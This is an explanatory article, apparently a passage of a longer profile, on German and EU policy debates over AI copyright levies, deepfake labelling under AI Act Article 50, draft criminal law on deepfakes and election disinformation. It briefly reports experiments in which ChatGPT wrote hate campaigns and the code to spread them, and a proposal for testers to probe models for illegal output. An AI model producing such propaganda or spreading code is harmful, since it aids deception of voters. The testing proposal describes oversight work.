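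The Berlin think tank iRights.Lab doubts that copyright can solve the problem at all. Its *Der GenKI-IR-Report* (2026), funded by the federal research ministry, argues that nobody can reliably measure how much one article contributes to an AI company's revenue. Copyright payments would also miss Wikipedia, open research archives and others that supply AI companies with material outside the usual licensing system. And if authors and publishers closed off their work, models would become worse and more biased. iRights.Lab therefore proposes an EU-wide levy on those who profit from AI, with the proceeds reserved for repairing the damage.

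The levy avoids having to trace individual works, but if it replaced the veto, authors could no longer refuse the use of their work. An opt-in would preserve that right, though a freelance journalist might have little choice but to sign it away in a publisher's contract. As far as is known, Rößner has not publicly backed either model. The levy resembles the funds for journalism that she and her colleagues proposed in 2013, and an independent body would likewise have to distribute any money for the press.

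## What has she said about labelling, deepfakes and election disinformation?

On 24 May 2023, Rößner asked Hacker about disinformation before turning to the copyright veto. Hacker saw a loophole in the DSA, because its rules did not fit AI models. Rößner asked what the German parliament could do about it, possibly even before the AI Act came into force. In the Bundestag's record she uses the word "Gefahrenabwehr" (averting danger), which German lawyers know from police law. She did not dispute the loophole and seemed to think a national remedy was at least worth discussing, but she did not propose one.

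### A German stopgap

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a hundred posts accusing a candidate of taking bribes. The DSA's rules on illegal content bind services that store or spread what other people write, so they do not apply while the posts exist only on the user's screen. Once the user publishes the posts on Facebook, the company must let people report them and must deal with the reports. Hacker said that by then Pandora's box was already open. In his opening remarks, he had mentioned experiments in which ChatGPT wrote hate campaigns and the code to spread them as widely as possible.

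Hacker suggested "eine Art NetzDG 2.0" (a kind of NetzDG 2.0) until the EU adapted the DSA. The original NetzDG, a 2017 federal law, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Under his proposal, registered non-governmental organisations, and perhaps a public authority, would test AI models. If a prompt produced instructions for a biological bomb or clearly illegal hate speech, the testers would tell the developer, who would have to fix the problem very quickly. He took the idea from the DSA's trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports platforms must handle first.

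Developers could probably accept such a duty, since they would only have to respond to misuses a tester had demonstrated, not foresee every one. Rößner later defended a similar principle for platforms. But Hacker answered only part of her question. She had asked about disinformation, but both of his examples were dangerous or illegal material, and much disinformation is lawful. For example, an invented report that a party secretly plans to cut pensions usually breaks no German law, so the testers would have had no grounds to demand a change. Developers also could not fix copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

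EU law would have been another obstacle. In November 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in Austria's dispute with Google, Meta and TikTok that a member state may not impose general duties on online services based elsewhere in the Union. OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users a few months later. Germany never passed a NetzDG 2.0, and its law implementing the DSA repealed most of the original in May 2024.

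### Who should label what

Rößner mentioned labelling only in her opening statement as chair, where she reported the European Parliament's plans without saying whether she agreed. Parsa Marvi of the Social Democrats and Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the Free Democrats asked the experts about labelling.

Hacker told Funke-Kaiser that nobody needed to know whether AI had written a birthday card. He wanted professional users to disclose publicly that they were using AI, which might even serve as a seal of quality. He also wanted mandatory labels on social networks, backed by fines, because people would soon be unable to tell whether photos and videos were real. He did not say whether the person uploading a video or the network should be responsible for labelling it.

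Wachter wanted to require the makers of AI systems to label what their systems produce. She conceded that some people would remove the labels, but didn't think this was an argument against the law, since people break every law. She proposed making it illegal to remove a watermark. Weßels also called for a clear duty to label, but said it could be a voluntary commitment because she feared over-regulation. Schabhüser, of the Federal Office for Information Security, said people could no longer trust that words or images were authentic, and proposed tools that would give citizens a score for how likely it was that AI had made something.

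Hacker doubted that such tools would work well. He said detection was a matter of probability and might reach 60 per cent. If that means a tool is right six times out of ten, it would be almost useless on a platform where most videos are genuine. If ten of 1,000 videos were fake, it would catch six of them and wrongly flag 396 genuine videos.

Hacker used this weakness to argue for mandatory labels, but it also makes them harder to enforce, because an authority that cannot recognise a fake cannot fine anyone for failing to label it. A labelling duty therefore works best on companies, parties and newsrooms, which can be identified and have something to lose. An anonymous account set up to deceive voters has little reason to comply, and labels may even help it a little if viewers come to assume that unlabelled content is real.

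### The Scholz video

Rößner does not appear to have commented publicly on any particular deepfake, though she may have done so in plenary speeches or press releases. The most obvious one to comment on was a November 2023 video that seemed to show Chancellor Olaf Scholz announcing an application to ban the far-right party AfD. The art collective Zentrum für Politische Schönheit had made it as part of a campaign for such a ban. Bitkom's *Maßnahmen gegen Desinformation & Deepfakes im Superwahljahr 2024* (2024), a policy brief from the digital industry's association, cites the video as a German example of a deepfake. The government took legal action, and in February 2024 a Berlin court prohibited the collective from distributing the video.

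A simple rule is hard to apply to this case because the video imitated an official address well enough to mislead a casual viewer, but it was also political art by a well-known group that wanted people to know who had made it.

Other Greens addressed election disinformation more directly. In September 2024 Haßelmann and Künast (2024), two senior members of Rößner's parliamentary group, complained that the chancellor and the government, which included their own party, were not giving the subject enough priority. They called for a task force to coordinate all countermeasures, effective regulation of platforms, independent supervision with real sanctions, and better media literacy. Rößner did not sign the text, but she would probably have agreed with much of it, given her views on platforms.

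### The empty chairs of January 2025

The Digital Committee invited X, TikTok and Meta to its pre-election meeting on disinformation on 29 January 2025. On the Monday of that week, all three declined, saying they were busy and the invitation had come at too short notice. Rößner told the meeting that the committee had given its usual notice. She had written to them again the day before the meeting, but only X replied, declining again. She called their absence "gelinde gesagt, nicht akzeptabel" (to put it mildly, not acceptable).

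According to the Bundestag's record, she said this expressly as chair, and the speakers for the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats were just as angry. Maximilian Mordhorst of the Free Democrats thought the cause might lie in Washington, where the new vice-president, JD Vance, had threatened tariffs over the DSA. He suspected that the American companies no longer thought they had to answer to a German committee.

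Rößner, speaking for the Greens, then questioned the European Commission's representative, Renate Nikolay. She asked what it meant for the risks to society that Meta, Google and YouTube were scaling back their commitments. Mark Zuckerberg had just announced that Meta would stop working with fact-checkers in the United States. Nikolay replied that Meta had not changed its commitments under the EU's code against disinformation, but that Google had dropped fact-checking. X had left the code after Elon Musk bought the company.

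Rößner's other questions were about protecting minors and whether researchers were getting the data that the DSA promises them. She did not ask about deepfakes, but Nikolay raised them, saying the Commission had been very afraid of them before the 2024 European elections. The Commission had therefore used its election guidelines to ask the large platforms to label AI-generated content, more than two years before the AI Act's own labelling duty applied.

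Klaus Müller, president of the Federal Network Agency, which coordinates the DSA's enforcement in Germany, described an exercise planned for that week. He gave two scenarios, neither of which depends on whether AI made a post. In the first, a defamatory post about a leading candidate appears on the Saturday before the vote. This tests whether the media authorities, the police, the platforms and the parties have each other's telephone numbers and can get an illegal post taken down within hours. In the second, a platform has wrongly blocked a party's account and must restore it just as fast.

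The discussion ended after an hour. The Christian Democrats had just won a plenary vote on migration with the AfD's help, and the Social Democrats and Greens called emergency meetings of their parliamentary groups. Rößner had no time to hear Müller's answer on smaller platforms, and the groups that had not yet spoken had to send their questions in writing.

### What Article 50 requires

The AI Act now includes some version of most of what the experts advised in 2023. Under Article 50, developers must mark the output of generative systems so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The Act's definition of a deepfake, quoted in Härtlein's *Regulierung von Deepfakes vor dem Hintergrund des § 201b StGB-E* (2025), covers fakes of real objects, places and institutions as well as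 people. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and iRights.Lab's *prompt Ausgabe Februar 2026* (2026) treated that date as long settled. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, but it proposed no delay for the disclosure of deepfakes.

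Makers of obviously artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works have a lighter duty. They must still disclose a deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in a film's credits. BVDW (2024), the German digital economy association, points out that the Act restricts deepfakes but does not ban them in principle. Whether the Scholz video would have qualified for this lighter duty depends on how obvious its satire was, which is debatable.

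Journalism has a narrower exception, which covers only text. Publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can print an AI-written council report without a label if an editor has checked it and takes responsibility for it, but it must still label an AI-made video of the mayor.

The AI Act does not require people who use AI for private purposes to disclose deepfakes, so Hacker's birthday card would not need a label. This exemption also covers a private citizen who posts a fake video of a candidate. Such posts have to be addressed through the DSA, which lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against risks to society. The AI Act does not include Wachter's general ban on removing watermarks. The machine-readable marks it requires could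 make detection tools much more reliable than Hacker expected, but only if the mark is still in the file, and someone running an open model at home may be able to turn the marking off.

### Criminal law

Labelling a deepfake does little for the person whose face or voice was used without permission. German law already punishes insult and defamation, with heavier penalties for defaming politicians, and gives people a right to their own image. It had no separate offence for deepfakes while Rößner sat in the Bundestag.

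The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, tried to create a criminal offence for deepfakes in July 2024. Its draft section 201b of the Criminal Code would punish anyone who violates another person's rights by distributing a deceptively realistic fake of that person. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison, or five if the fake is made public or concerns the most intimate areas of life. Exceptions would protect art, research and reporting. The draft lapsed with the early election, and the Bundesrat reintroduced it in July 2025.

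This offence would cover both political and sexual deepfakes, but the later debate was mostly about sexual ones. Das Parlament reported that the case of the television presenter Collien Fernandes led to a Bundestag debate in 2026 on tougher laws. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig wanted to criminalise deepfakes, secret recordings in saunas and unauthorised tracking with devices such as AirTags. A Green legal expert called Germany a "Täterparadies" (a paradise for perpetrators) for digital sexual violence. Neither Hubig's plan nor the Bundesrat's draft was law yet. An EU directive obliges Germany to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but has no comparable requirement for fakes of candidates.

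In the foreword to a report on deepfakes, a committee of the Bundestag elected in 2025 wrote that some members of parliament had found their own image or voice used without consent. The committee named election campaigns and sexual abuse as the main dangers, and said the technology could be useful in art, education and science.

### Were the fears exaggerated?

There is little evidence that deepfakes did the serious damage many people expected in the 2024 elections. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton looked at 78 cases of AI use in elections that year and found that half involved no intent to deceive. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the political misinformation its fact-checkers identified during major elections. The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted something like this in 2023, arguing that there was already more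 misinformation than people wanted to consume, so a larger supply would change little.

Forgers also use simpler methods. Bitkom's brief mentions a video that President Erdoğan shared before Turkey's 2023 election. It was spliced together from separate clips and seemed to link his main rival to a terrorist organisation. Shortly before the German election of 2025, videos appeared to show officials tampering with postal votes in Leipzig and Hamburg. These relied more on fake ballot papers than on AI, and the security authorities suspected a Russian campaign. Article 50 does not apply to such forgeries.

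It is also hard to show that disinformation of any kind changes an election result. At a Science Media Center (2024) briefing before the European elections, the communication researcher Philipp Müller said that scholars could document quite well how much disinformation there was on social media, but that its effect on elections was much harder to determine. Science Media Center's *Soziale Medien, Recht und die Wahl in Deutschland* (2025), published two days before the federal election, adds that disinformation and social media alone cannot explain polarisation or the success of populist parties.

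Campaigns also use AI for purposes other than deception. In *KI und Wahlen*, a paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Muñoz and Laumann call 2024 the first year AI played a significant part in German campaigning. The study *A new face of political advertising* compared the synthetic images that German parties posted on social media before the 2025 election. The AfD used noticeably more of them than other parties, mainly for emotional and ideological messages. Most looked like photographs, and many had no clear label.

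In December 2024 the main parties other than the AfD and the BSW signed a fairness agreement with promises about the use of AI. The AfD used AI images most but had promised nothing, which is the weakness of the voluntary commitment that Weßels was ready to accept. Article 50 now binds every party, but it might not cover all such images. If an image shows an invented family or gang of criminals, no real person appears in it, and lawyers can dispute whether it is a deepfake.

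Deepfakes from 2026 provide a stronger reply to the sceptics. Before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, a deepfake newsreader on YouTube presented an invented story warning that the established parties might manipulate the postal vote to cheat the AfD of victory. It was one of many such videos, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Deepfakes von Politikern* likewise reported growing numbers of attacks with fake videos around that summer's state and local elections. The evidence from 2024 predates these videos, and AI has since become much better and cheaper. Such a video can also do harm without changing any votes if it leads viewers to reject the result.

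The reports show that fake videos were more common, but not that voters believed them. The claim about postal votes is much older than the technology, and AI mainly made it easier to present as news. The draft section 201b would not help if the newsreader is invented, because it protects only real people. A labelling duty helps only if the authorities can find whoever made the video.

To measure the effect, researchers would need to know who saw such videos and how the platforms' algorithms spread them. Rößner had asked about access to such data in January 2025, and Nikolay admitted that even access to public data was not yet working well. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply for internal data from the largest platforms. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.
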